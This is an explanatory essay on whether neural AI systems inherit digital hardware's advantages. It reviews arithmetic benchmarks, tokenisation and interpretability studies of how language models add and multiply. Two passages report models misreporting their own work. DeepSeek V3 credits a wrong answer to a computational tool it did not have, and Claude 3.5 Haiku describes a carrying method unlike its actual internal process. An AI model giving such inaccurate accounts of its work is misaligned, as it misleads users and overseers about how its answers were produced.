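# Do neural AI systems inherit the speed and memory advantages of digital hardware?

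## What would it mean for an AI to inherit the advantages of its hardware?

Digital computers do a few things far better than brains. They calculate exactly, store data without loss, perform billions of operations a second one after another, and copy files perfectly. Nearly all of today's AI runs on digital computers, but it takes the form of neural networks, which get their abilities from training on examples rather than from hand-written rules. It is far from obvious which of the computer's advantages a neural network inherits.

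A chip built for AI performs trillions of multiplications a second, each correct to the precision of its number format. Yet a language model (a neural network that produces text) running on that chip can add two long numbers wrongly, while a one-line program on an old laptop gets the sum right. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found such errors in every leading model they tested without a code tool.

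A chip can do all of its own arithmetic correctly and the network running on it can still give a wrong answer to a sum that the user typed. This is because the chip is computing the multiplications inside the network, billions of them for each fragment of a word, and not the user's sum itself.

### Turing and Hofstadter on machines that add badly

The idea that a thinking machine might be bad at arithmetic predates such machines. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator types questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after a pause of about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column into the hundreds column produces exactly this error.

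Turing didn't comment on the slip or say whether the respondent was the machine or the person. The same figure appears in the original printing in *Mind*, so no later typesetter introduced it. Later in the paper, he considered the objection that an interrogator could unmask the machine with arithmetic problems because of its "deadly accuracy". He answered that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. Given that passage, both the wrong answer and the pause before it look like a disguise. Turing seems to have assumed that the machine could add well, since he remarked that a man pretending to be the machine would fail at once because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate. The dialogue is therefore a weaker forerunner of today's failures than it appears when quoted alone.

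In the same discussion, Turing drew a more useful distinction between "errors of functioning", where a fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended, and "errors of conclusion", where the machine works as built but its output, read as a statement, is false. One of his examples was a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, generalising from past cases, a method that he wrote must sometimes lead to wrong results. A language model is fairly similar to that machine, since its training generalises from an enormous body of text. When it gives a wrong sum on a working chip, the chip has made no error of functioning.

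Douglas Hofstadter came much closer to the truth in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and guessed that it might not. He pointed out that people's brains also do elaborate calculations, yet nobody can add up a grocery bill by feeding it directly into their neurons. An intelligent program would represent the number 2 as a concept with many associations, where an ordinary computer uses a couple of bits, and those associations would slow down its addition. One could give the program a pocket calculator, but it would then be like a person using one, a fallible thinker relying on a separate device that is dependable but does not think.

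Hofstadter offered this as speculation. He was also guessing about speed more than accuracy, and the associations he had in mind may have little to do with why current models add badly. His argument has lasted in its general form, which is that the parts of a mind can have an ability that the mind as a whole can't use.

### Bostrom's list

By 2014, the better-known expectation was that AI would inherit the advantages of its hardware. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages available to digital minds, five from hardware and five from software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage in full.

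The first hardware advantage is speed. Neurons peak at about 200 operations a second and microprocessors at about 2 billion, seven orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom inferred that whatever a brain does in under a second cannot use much more than a hundred sequential steps, so brains have to do many things in parallel. Signals inside a computer can also travel at the speed of light, compared with at most 120 metres a second along a nerve fibre, and a computer can be as large as a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. On storage, Bostrom put human working memory at four or five items and cited one estimate that an adult has stored about a billion bits in total, less than a cheap smartphone holds. The last advantage is reliability, since transistors are less noisy than neurons and don't tire.

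Bostrom's list of software advantages includes the ease of editing and duplicating a digital mind. Copies could share a goal without the friction of human groups, and could share memories by swapping data files. Designers could also add specialised modules for tasks such as engineering, like those that evolution gave people for vision.

Four advantages of digital hardware matter when asking what a neural network inherits: exact calculation, storage, serial speed and copying. The last three come from Bostrom's list. Exact calculation is not on it. The closest item is reliability, where he noted that a digital brain could save some effort by using dependable, high-precision components, but a mind built from such components would not necessarily be good at arithmetic.

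Bostrom was careful to describe most of these advantages as things the hardware permits. Better hardware will "make it possible" for digital minds to have larger working memories, and new algorithms "may" come along that exploit fast serial processing. He even gave an example of a mind's design blocking what the hardware allows. The first digital emulations of human brains would be unable to swap memories, because direct transfer needs a standard format and those brains would have none. He was writing three years before the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. In later arguments about dangerous AI, writers tend to treat the items on his list as settled properties of any machine intelligence.

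### How a language model produces text

Whether a neural AI system inherits a given advantage of its hardware depends on how these models work. The basic procedure is short enough to illustrate with Turing's own sum.

A model's abilities lie in its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that each set the strength of one connection between simple units in a layered network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training adjusts these strengths whenever the network makes mistakes. Any skill the model has at addition came from training that contained sums and rewarded correct answers, not from a rule someone wrote into the weights. After training, the weights usually stay the same, however many people use the model.

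The model receives text as tokens, which are often fragments of words. For numbers, they are short runs of digits. Bie and colleagues explain that the software that prepares text for OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 splits numbers from the left into groups of three digits, with any remainder forming a shorter last group. Turing's 34957 therefore becomes 349 and 57, and 70764 becomes 707 and 64. The correct sum has six digits, so it splits in a different place, into 105 and 721.

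The network then performs a forward pass, in which it turns the tokens into lists of numbers and sends them through its layers once, in order. A mechanism called attention lets each position use information from the positions before it. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program that runs the model picks one token, either the one with the highest score or one drawn at random, with higher scores more likely to be chosen. It adds that token to the text and starts another pass. An ordinary language model writes all its text this way, one token per pass.

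For Turing's sum, the model has to produce 105 in the pass that generates the first piece of the answer. The 5 depends on a carry from the hundreds column, but the model has not yet written anything about that column or the ones to its right. A person adding on paper would start from the rightmost column and would already have worked out the carry.

The number of layers is fixed, so each pass contains a fixed number of steps that must run one after another. The length of the longest chain of such steps is the computation's serial depth. A model can increase this depth by writing more tokens, since each new pass can build on the output of earlier ones. This is one reason a chain of thought helps. The model writes out intermediate steps as ordinary tokens before giving its answer, for example by adding the sum column by column and recording the carries. Bengio and colleagues credit this technique,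 and the extra computation it requires when the model is used, with large recent gains in mathematics and science.

The context window is all the text that the model can take into account at one time, including its own output. To avoid recomputing everything for every new token, the software keeps the internal values needed to process later tokens in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values", the two sets of numbers that attention uses). The cache serves as a kind of working memory and normally disappears some time after the conversation ends.

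The speed of an AI system can mean either its serial speed or its throughput, and people often confuse the two. Serial speed is how fast one copy of the model produces tokens one after another. Throughput is the total number of tokens per second that the hardware produces across all users or copies. A data centre can have very high throughput even if each conversation runs at a modest speed.

Finally, a model can make a tool call. It writes tokens in an agreed format that name an outside program and its input, such as a line of code that adds 34957 and 70764. Software outside the network recognises the format, runs the code on an ordinary processor and pastes the result, 105721, into the context as text. The model continues from there, but the network did not do the addition.

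### Chip, model and system

A digital advantage can be present at three levels: the chip, the model and the whole system. The model has the advantage if the trained network can perform the relevant task without calling an outside program, and the ability is then native. The system has it if the model can perform the task with the help of its tools, its files and the program that runs it. Engineers call the software that supplies these extras scaffolding. Scaffolding may also let the model make repeated attempts or work alongside other copies of itself.

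Lawyers have paid considerable attention to the line between model and system because the European Union's AI Act puts different duties on the providers of each. Under Recital 97, a model becomes a system only when it gains further components, such as a user interface. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 80 policy, standards and technical documents, as well as the academic literature, and finds that existing definitions are unclear about this boundary. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, which specifies exactly how the parameters turn inputs into outputs. A small add-on of extra trained weights is therefore part of the model,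 but a database that the model searches is part of the system, as are the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation.

Sun and colleagues wanted a distinction that regulators can apply. For questions about ability, we can usually use a simpler test and check whether the model still has the ability without its tools. If a model adds forty-digit numbers correctly with a code tool but makes mistakes without one, exact addition is an ability of the system and is not native to the model.

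The test leaves two borderline cases. Even basic use of a language model needs a small program that picks each token and feeds it back in, and on a strict reading that program is already part of a system. The other case is the KV cache, since Sun and colleagues exclude temporary results of computation from the model. But the program adds no knowledge or skill, and the cache holds only what the weights computed from the text. It seems fair to count both as part of running the model, which makes a chain of thought native as well, but a notes file that the scaffolding saves and reloads the next day is a tool.

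For many practical purposes, it makes sense to judge a model together with its tools, since hardly anyone now uses a leading model without them. But the distinction between the model and its tools still matters. A tool works only on what the model passes to it, so if the model estimates a figure partway through an argument without calling a tool, the processor's exact arithmetic does not improve the estimate. The people running a system can also log a tool's use or switch it off, which they cannot do with an ability spread through the weights.

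Copying fits the test least well, because a model without tools cannot copy anything, including itself. Another program has to duplicate the file of weights. It is more useful to ask how much of the system's state the copy includes. The weights are copied exactly, but the KV cache and any saved notes are included only if someone copies them too.

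## How accurately do language models calculate without a calculator?

Exact calculation is the easiest of the four advantages to test, since a short program can generate thousands of sums and check every answer. Even so, the published results appear to conflict. In a February 2026 test, most leading models made mistakes when adding 20-digit numbers. In an October test, three leading models multiplied 20-digit numbers without an error. The second test used newer models, and the two tests may also have differed in how much the models wrote before answering.

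A language model can answer an arithmetic problem immediately, reason in writing first, or call a code tool. The model itself has the ability to calculate in the first two cases, but when it calls a tool, that ability belongs to the combined system of model and tool.

Tests often leave unclear whether the model reasoned before answering. Many recent models write hidden reasoning first unless someone turns this off, so a model may have done so even if the prompt asked for only the answer.

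### Google's test of long addition

Bie and colleagues, all at Google, ran the February test. They gave each model 10,000 sums, using 100 random pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt asked for A + B and told the model to write just the answer. The marking was generous. A program removed commas and looked for the string of digits closest to the correct sum, so a reply that gave the right number and then changed to a wrong one still passed.

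Six models took the test without tools: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. All six became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most had a noticeable error rate at 20 digits. GPT-5 held up best, staying above roughly 70% at every length. The decline was uneven, with GPT-5 doing better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which Bie and colleagues connect to its three-digit tokens.

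The prompt suggests that the models answered immediately, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, and the paper does not give their reasoning settings. The results are probably best read as what a user would get from these 2025 models by asking only for a sum.

Bie and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. It usually wrote a short Python script, and its accuracy did not drop with length as the others' did. It still got some sums wrong. In some cases it never called the tool. In others the processor computed the sum correctly, but the network made a mistake when copying the long number from its context.

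### Shifted numbers and wrong carries

Most of the mistakes fall into two types, both familiar from school arithmetic. The first is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted sideways. For example, the correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted a wrong answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass that check about 0.002% of the time.

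The second type is a wrong carry in a borderline column, one that adds up to 9 or 10 including any incoming carry. The model carries from a 9 or fails to carry from a 10, so the next digit to the left is one too high or one too low. The slip in Turing's dialogue was also a dropped carry, but it would not count here because his tens column adds up to 12. Current models rarely make that mistake, and their carrying errors are concentrated in borderline columns.

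Carry errors and misaligned numbers together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These are shares of each model's errors, not error rates. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly got carries wrong, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also gave answers that were far too long, a few of them thousands of digits.

A wrong carry often makes only one digit of the answer wrong, while misaligning digits can make nearly all of them wrong. A person glancing at a 60-digit number would be unlikely to notice either error.

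Borderline columns are hard partly because a model writes its answer from the left, as with Turing's sum. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that the models it studied estimated each carry from only the next column to the right. This works fairly well for adding two numbers but much worse for four, as in 147 + 245 + 312 + 104.

### How small error rates add up

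Suppose a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and makes no other mistakes. If a sum has n borderline columns, the model gets the whole sum right with probability (1 − p)^n.

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 19 are borderline: 10 add up to 9 and 9 add up to 10. If a carry comes in from the right, the borderline pairs are instead the 9 that add up to 8 and the 10 that add up to 9, which is again 19. So n, the number of borderline columns, averages about 9.5 for two random 50-digit numbers.

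If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability p = 1%, its chance of a correct 50-digit sum is 0.99^9.5, or about 91%. With p = 5%, the chance is about 61%. A 100-digit sum has twice as many borderline columns, 19, which lowers the chances to about 83% with p = 1% and 38% with p = 5%.

To test this, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 borderline columns, typically about 75 digits long. They set p for each model so that the formula reproduced its overall error rate on these sums. Because this guaranteed a match on the overall rate, they tested whether the formula also predicted how many borderline columns a model would get through before its first carrying error. The match was close for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models were less likely than predicted to make an error at the last borderline column, near the right-hand end of the number.

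So treating wrong carries as independent is a decent approximation, but the formula leaves out misalignment and therefore overestimates the accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Under this law, lowering p lets a model add longer numbers but never makes its addition exact. A model gets half its sums right at about 71 digits when p = 5% and at about 363 digits when p = 1%. An ordinary program for adding long numbers stays exact until the computer runs out of memory.

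### Multiplication

Multiplication is harder for language models than addition. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) examined multiplication to study how models handle problems with many steps. Long multiplication of two 5-digit numbers takes 25 single-digit products, and two 20-digit numbers take 400, before any addition. If a model had an independent 1% chance of getting each product wrong, it would get all of them right 78% of the time for the 5-digit numbers and 2% of the time for the 20-digit numbers.

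The clearest evidence on how accurately models answer without working comes from small models. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five of them on 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from single-digit numbers to three-digit by four-digit ones. A limit of ten output tokens left almost no room for working. Accuracy ranged from 25% for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B. The larger Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of the three-by-three-digit problems right, but its wrong answers across the whole set were off by an average of 1.1%.

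Unlike addition errors, these errors did not cluster around borderline carries, so the carry calculation above is a poor guide to multiplication, at least in models of this size. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for guessing. The Llama and Gemma models did not show this pattern.

There is less evidence on how well the largest models do sums without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers 37 benchmarks on which models had to answer this way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for the earlier GPT-5.5. It improved most clearly on tasks that need several steps in sequence, so its arithmetic may well have improved too, but a count across mixed benchmarks doesn't measure accuracy on long sums.

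In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) tested larger models on 10,000 multiplication problems, each presented as text, as an image and, where possible, as audio. They measured difficulty by "arithmetic load", the total number of digits in the two factors multiplied by the number of nonzero digits. The load of 47 × 36 is 4 × 4 = 16. Two five-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 100, and accuracy was often close to zero around that load.

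Accuracy can drop very steeply as the numbers get longer. Balter and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on multiplication problems typed as numerals. For numbers without zeros, the curve implies about 96% accuracy when multiplying a three-digit number by a four-digit one, 68% for two four-digit numbers, and 12% for a four-digit number and a five-digit one. At a load of 100, it implies less than 1%. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every format, so misreading was not the main cause of the errors.

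The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made no mistakes up to a load of 100 and began to make them only near 360, on products such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour for each format, while the others took minutes. Its written reasoning seems the most likely explanation, though Balter and colleagues did not test this by running the same model with and without reasoning. The collapse near 100 therefore probably applies to models that write little before they answer, rather than to language models in general.

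Anand's informal test, *LLM Mental Math* (2025), supports the same conclusion. It has seven multiplication problems, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025, about a quarter of the 50 models tested could multiply two six-digit numbers, a tenth could multiply two seven-digit numbers, and none could multiply the two nine-digit numbers. In June 2026, Anand ran newer models five times on each problem, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right.

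Anand allowed the models to reason, and the transcripts in *are llms any good at mental math*, the write-up of the 2025 round, show them writing out their steps. OpenAI's o3-mini-high split 8,901,234 into 8,900,000 and 1,234, multiplied each part by 1,234,567 and added the results correctly. DeepSeek V3 wrote out several conflicting answers to the same problem and settled on a wrong one, which it attributed to "a reliable computational tool", though it had no such tool. A model's own account of how it got a number is therefore weak evidence of the conditions it was working under, such as whether it had a calculator.

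The test is too small to support strong conclusions, since five correct answers out of five on the hardest product are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. That product is also a well-known curiosity, so the answer could have been in a model's training data.

The 2025 score of zero can't be used to judge the models, because Anand's marking program would have marked a correct answer wrong. The answer has 18 digits, and the marker, an ordinary JavaScript program, rounded it because its number format was too short. Anand fixed the answer key for the 2026 round but did not rerun the older models.

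### The newest models, with reasoning allowed

The October test is a better guide to current models. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 220 problems on 31 October 2026, using a method fixed in advance. It set 20 problems at each of eleven sizes: sums of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 digits, and products of two numbers with 2, 4, 6, 10, 15 or 20 digits each. The leading models ran with reasoning set to high and could write up to 32,768 tokens. The test included a member of OpenAI's GPT-6 family but none of Anthropic's Claude Fable models.

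| Model | 100-digit sums (of 20) | 300-digit sums (of 20) | 1,000-digit sums (of 20) | 20-digit products (of 20) | All problems (of 220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 149 |

The top three models got every product right, and every sum of up to 100 digits. These lengths include all those at which Bie and colleagues had found serious trouble. The sample is small here too, and 20 correct answers out of 20 cannot rule out a true accuracy of 86%. But each model got all 120 products right, which makes an overall accuracy below about 97% unlikely for products like these.

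A 1,000-digit sum has about 190 borderline columns, so under the earlier formula, GPT-6.1 Sol's 19 correct sums out of 20 would correspond to one wrong carry in roughly 3,700 such columns. This is a crude estimate because it rests on a single failure and assumes that borderline carries were the only source of error.

The models failed in two ways. Most of the weaker models' errors, and 9 of Gemini 4 Argon's 13, came from running out of tokens before reaching an answer, which a user can see. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished every problem well within the limit, but their seven wrong answers looked just like their right ones. These differed from the correct sums in 1 to 637 digits.

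Reasoning also does not help every model. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 problems without reasoning and only 3 with it, because the model kept writing until it reached its token limit.

### Can a model be exact?

Mohsenvand ran this comparison to test a system, also called Sketchpad, that answered all 220 problems correctly. Sketchpad uses a retrained version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model that answered 23 correctly on its own. An ordinary program lays the problem out on a grid and shows the network three cells at a time. The network supplies the digit and the carry, and the program writes them down and moves on. Only 2,446 different views are possible, and Mohsenvand checked that the network handles all of them correctly. The system is therefore exact for numbers of any length, provided the program is also correct.

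The guarantee depends on the network reading only the three cells. Mohsenvand proved that if each step can also read the earlier steps, as in a chain of thought, no finite set of tests can show that a model is exact at every length. A model could pass every test up to some length and fail just beyond it. So high scores for GPT-6.1 Sol or its successors can show that errors are rare, but not that the model is as exact as a calculator.

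Sketchpad needs an outside program to keep its place, so it counts as a system under the definition used here, even though the network does all the calculating. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) comes closer to exact addition in a model that must reply with only the final number. An AI agent directly set some of the weights in small models, with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, instead of training those weights on examples. In all ten sessions, the resulting models correctly answered every one of 3,000 test sums of up to 30 digits, although the agent had been able to run them only on sums of up to 12 digits. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model and a version trained on the same practice material both became less accurate as the numbers got longer.

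Even these models are known to carry across only a limited number of columns. A run of five to eight consecutive columns can exceed that limit if the digits in each column add up to 9. A set of 3,000 random sums like the one in the test has less than a one-in-three chance of containing even a run of five, so a model with this flaw would probably still get a perfect score.

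## Why does a network on exact hardware calculate inexactly?

GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, has 6 billion weights and multiplies by nearly all of them each time it writes a token. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that GPT-J correctly answered 80.5% of the 10,000 possible sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The chip carried out billions of multiplications without a fault to produce each of the roughly 2,000 wrong answers.

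None of those multiplications was the addition itself. GPT-J represents "36" as a list of 4,096 numbers, as it would a fragment of a word, and "95" is one of tens of thousands of possible next tokens. The answer can therefore be wrong even when the hardware does all the arithmetic correctly, as can happen with a computer's weather forecast.

An ordinary processor can add because an engineer designed a circuit for addition. A network has to learn to add through training, which adjusts its weights to raise the score of whatever token came next in the training text. After "36 + 59 =" that token is usually "95", just as it is usually "Paris" after "the capital of France is". Any weights that give the right token the highest score are good enough, and weights that work for most of the sums in the data already achieve most of the available improvement.

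### Tokens and carries

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who runs a public contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers, says that addition requires pairing the right digits, adding each pair, and passing the carries along. Splitting numbers into tokens makes the digits harder to pair, and carrying is harder because the network writes its answer from left to right.

Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has a single token for every number up to 999, while Google's Gemma 2 gives each digit its own token. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) reports that, among 2026 models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 use single digits and IBM's Granite 4.2 uses chunks of one to three digits. A model that uses single digits has only 100 pairs to learn, while one that uses three-digit chunks has a million, most of which will rarely appear in sums in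 its training text.

Chunks also hide which column a digit belongs to. GPT-5, which groups digits from the left, splits the numbers in 34957 + 1234 into 349, 57 and 123, 4. The tens digits are 5 and 3, but the 5 begins the second token of its number and the 3 ends the first token of its own. The value of a token also varies, so 123 stands for 1,230 in 1234 but 12,300 in 12345. The network has to infer this value from the digits that follow, and a mistake would shift an entire number sideways, which is the misalignment that Google's researchers saw in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

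Carrying is awkward for a different reason. The first digit the model has to write can depend on the last digits of the numbers it is adding. For example, the sum of 444,444,444 and 555,555,555 is 999,999,999, but if the last digit of the first number is a 5 instead of a 4, the sum is 1,000,000,000 and every digit has changed.

Such long chains are rare, which makes them hard to learn. A column's carry depends on the columns further right only if its own two digits add up to 9, as 10 of the 100 possible pairs do. A network that looks one column to the right can therefore determine the carry with certainty 90% of the time on random numbers. With two columns this rises to 99%, and with three to 99.9%. Each further column helps a tenth as much as the one before, so training puts very little pressure on the network to handle long chains. This may be why the models in *The Lookahead Limitation*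 looked only one column ahead.

Writing the ones digit first would remove most of the difficulty, since each new digit would then depend on only two digits and one carry. Researchers who train small networks on arithmetic often reverse the numbers for this reason, but ordinary text doesn't write numbers in that order. A chain of thought avoids the problem because each written step is small enough for the network to have memorised. In a University of Illinois programming exercise, for example, a tiny model adds 82 and 78 by first writing that 2 + 8 = 10, with a carry of 1, and then that 8 + 7 + 1 = 16.

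Writing a step down also removes small errors from the calculation. Values inside a network vary continuously, and small errors can build up from layer to layer. But once the model has written a 6, the next pass starts from exactly 6, whether that token won by a wide margin or a narrow one. Digital circuits do something similar at every logic gate, where they restore a slightly wrong voltage to a clean 0 or 1. An ordinary language model has no such built-in correction within a single forward pass.

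### What researchers found inside the models

Researchers use activation patching to study how a network adds. They run the network on one problem, save the values at some point inside it, and paste them in while the network works on another problem. If the answer changes, that part of the network was involved. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, using problems in which every number was a single token.

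In Llama 3 8B, a few attention components copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. Neurons, the network's simple units, then build up the answer there in the second half of the layers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Many responded to a pattern a person can recognise. One, for example, was active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180. On 226 − 68, it slightly raised the scores of all answers in that range, including the correct one, 158.

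A set of such rules can single out an exact answer even though none of them is exact. The range from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. A hypothetical second rule for results ending in 8 would cut these to 158, 168 and 178, and a hypothetical third for results between 140 and 165 would leave only 158. Each active neuron adds a little to the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the network gives the answer with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules combine in no particular order. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one kind of rule.

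In this account, no neuron performs the subtraction. The method works when the rules overlap enough, but when they don't, the model can output a neighbouring number. Nikankin and colleagues mostly analysed problems the models answered correctly, so they have better evidence of how the models succeed than of how they fail.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that much of what GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent about a number a fits a short list of quantities: a itself, and the pair cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair works like the hand of a dial that goes round once every T numbers. When T is 10, for example, the hand points the same way for 36 and 46. A circle stretched out along a line is a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the numbers as lying on a generalised helix.

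Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the dial with period 10, 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. The total is 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. On the dial with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. The second dial would be enough if the network could read it perfectly, but its neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, compared with 36° on the first. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that the models use this method for accuracy, much as people use decimal digits instead of a slide rule.

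They tested the idea by replacing GPT-J's internal values for a number with values computed from the fitted helix. For addition, at the best layer, this had about 86% of the effect of pasting in the real values. For multiplication by 1.5 the figure was only 66%, so the helix does not fully capture how GPT-J represents numbers. They suspect that the network combines two helices into a third using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate the step that does this.

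The two accounts are probably more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 could be reading one direction on the dial with period 10, and one that responds to a range of results could be reading the dial with period 100. The accounts differ mainly on whether the whole process counts as an algorithm. Even if it does, GPT-J executes it with enough noise to get a fifth of two-digit sums wrong.

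Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They looked for features, patterns of internal activity with a recognisable meaning, and traced how each one influences the next. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths.

The first path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to one for a sum near 92. The second path works out the last digit. One feature responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and it leads to another for sums that end in 5. The model has in effect memorised this entry of the addition table. The two paths then combine to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

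This process never carries a 1. It gives the right answer as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. If the estimate had been 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which is the same answer that forgetting to carry would give.

The feature for 6 and 9 is active in text with no plus sign. In one example, the model predicted the year of an academic citation from the journal's volume number, 36, and its approximate founding date, 1960. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to add. But when they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add.

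Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they traced the paths in an approximate copy of the model before checking them in the original. The addition method they found can't extend directly to long numbers, because no rough estimate of a 50-digit sum will be within 5 of it. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* studied a one-layer network, trained only on addition, that handles each column in a separate stream and uses different methods for the first, middle and last digits. Large language models may do something similar on long sums, but these studies do not establish it.

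### Why ordinary training fails at four-digit multiplication

Estimating a long product or working out its last digits gives little help in finding its middle digits. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with all numbers written ones digit first. With standard training on questions and answers, it got less than 1% of the products right. A twelve-layer network did no better.

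The calculation itself is the one that children learn, arranged by column. Number the digits of the factors from the right, starting at 0, as a₀, a₁ and so on, and b₀, b₁ and so on. Column k collects every product aᵢbⱼ for which i + j = k. Adding the carry from the column before gives a running sum, which Bai and colleagues write as ĉₖ:

ĉₖ = (sum of aᵢbⱼ over i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

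The last digit of ĉₖ goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry. For 12 × 34, the ones column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the answer gets a 0, and the 1 carries over. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

In the product of two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on four single-digit products from its own column and a carry that depends on six more. Under standard training, the network quickly learned the ones, tens and leading digits, and later the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the leading digit. A plausible reason is that the leading digit mostly follows from the rough size of the factors and the ones digit from their last digits, much like the two paths in Claude, while there is no comparable shortcut for the middle digits.

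Bai and colleagues describe the network as stuck in a local optimum. Training makes small changes to the weights, each meant to reduce the error a little. At a local optimum, small changes no longer help, even though a much better set of weights exists further away. The middle digits were still producing an error signal, but following it did not reduce the error. By swapping single digits in the factors, the researchers found that the scores for the middle digits did not depend on all the digits they should have.

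The same two-layer design reached 100% accuracy on 1,000 test products when researchers trained it with implicit chain of thought, a method Deng and colleagues had developed earlier. At first, each training example shows the working between the question and the answer. For 12 × 34, this would be the partial products 48 and 360 and their running total, 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers delete eight more tokens from the start of the working, until none is left. The network still has to produce the answer, so it gradually learns to do the missing steps internally.

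The successful network learned to store partial products. At various positions, its first layer read one digit from each factor and stored information about their product. Its second layer then retrieved the stored products needed for the next digit. The network also represented digits on dials with periods of 2, 5 and 10, much like those in the large language models. The network with standard training neither stored partial products nor arranged the digits in any obvious way.

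To check their diagnosis, Bai and colleagues tried a second remedy that used no written working. They attached a simple readout to two attention components in the second layer and required it to predict ĉₖ at each digit of the answer. The training objective became

total error = ordinary prediction error + λ × (average squared error in ĉₖ)

where λ sets how much the added part counts. For 12 × 34, the readout's targets would be 8, 10 and 4. This gives more informative feedback than the final digits do. If the running sum is 10, then an estimate of 9 is nearly right and the squared error reflects this, but as answers the digits 9 and 0 are simply different tokens. With the extra objective, the two-layer network got 99% of products right.

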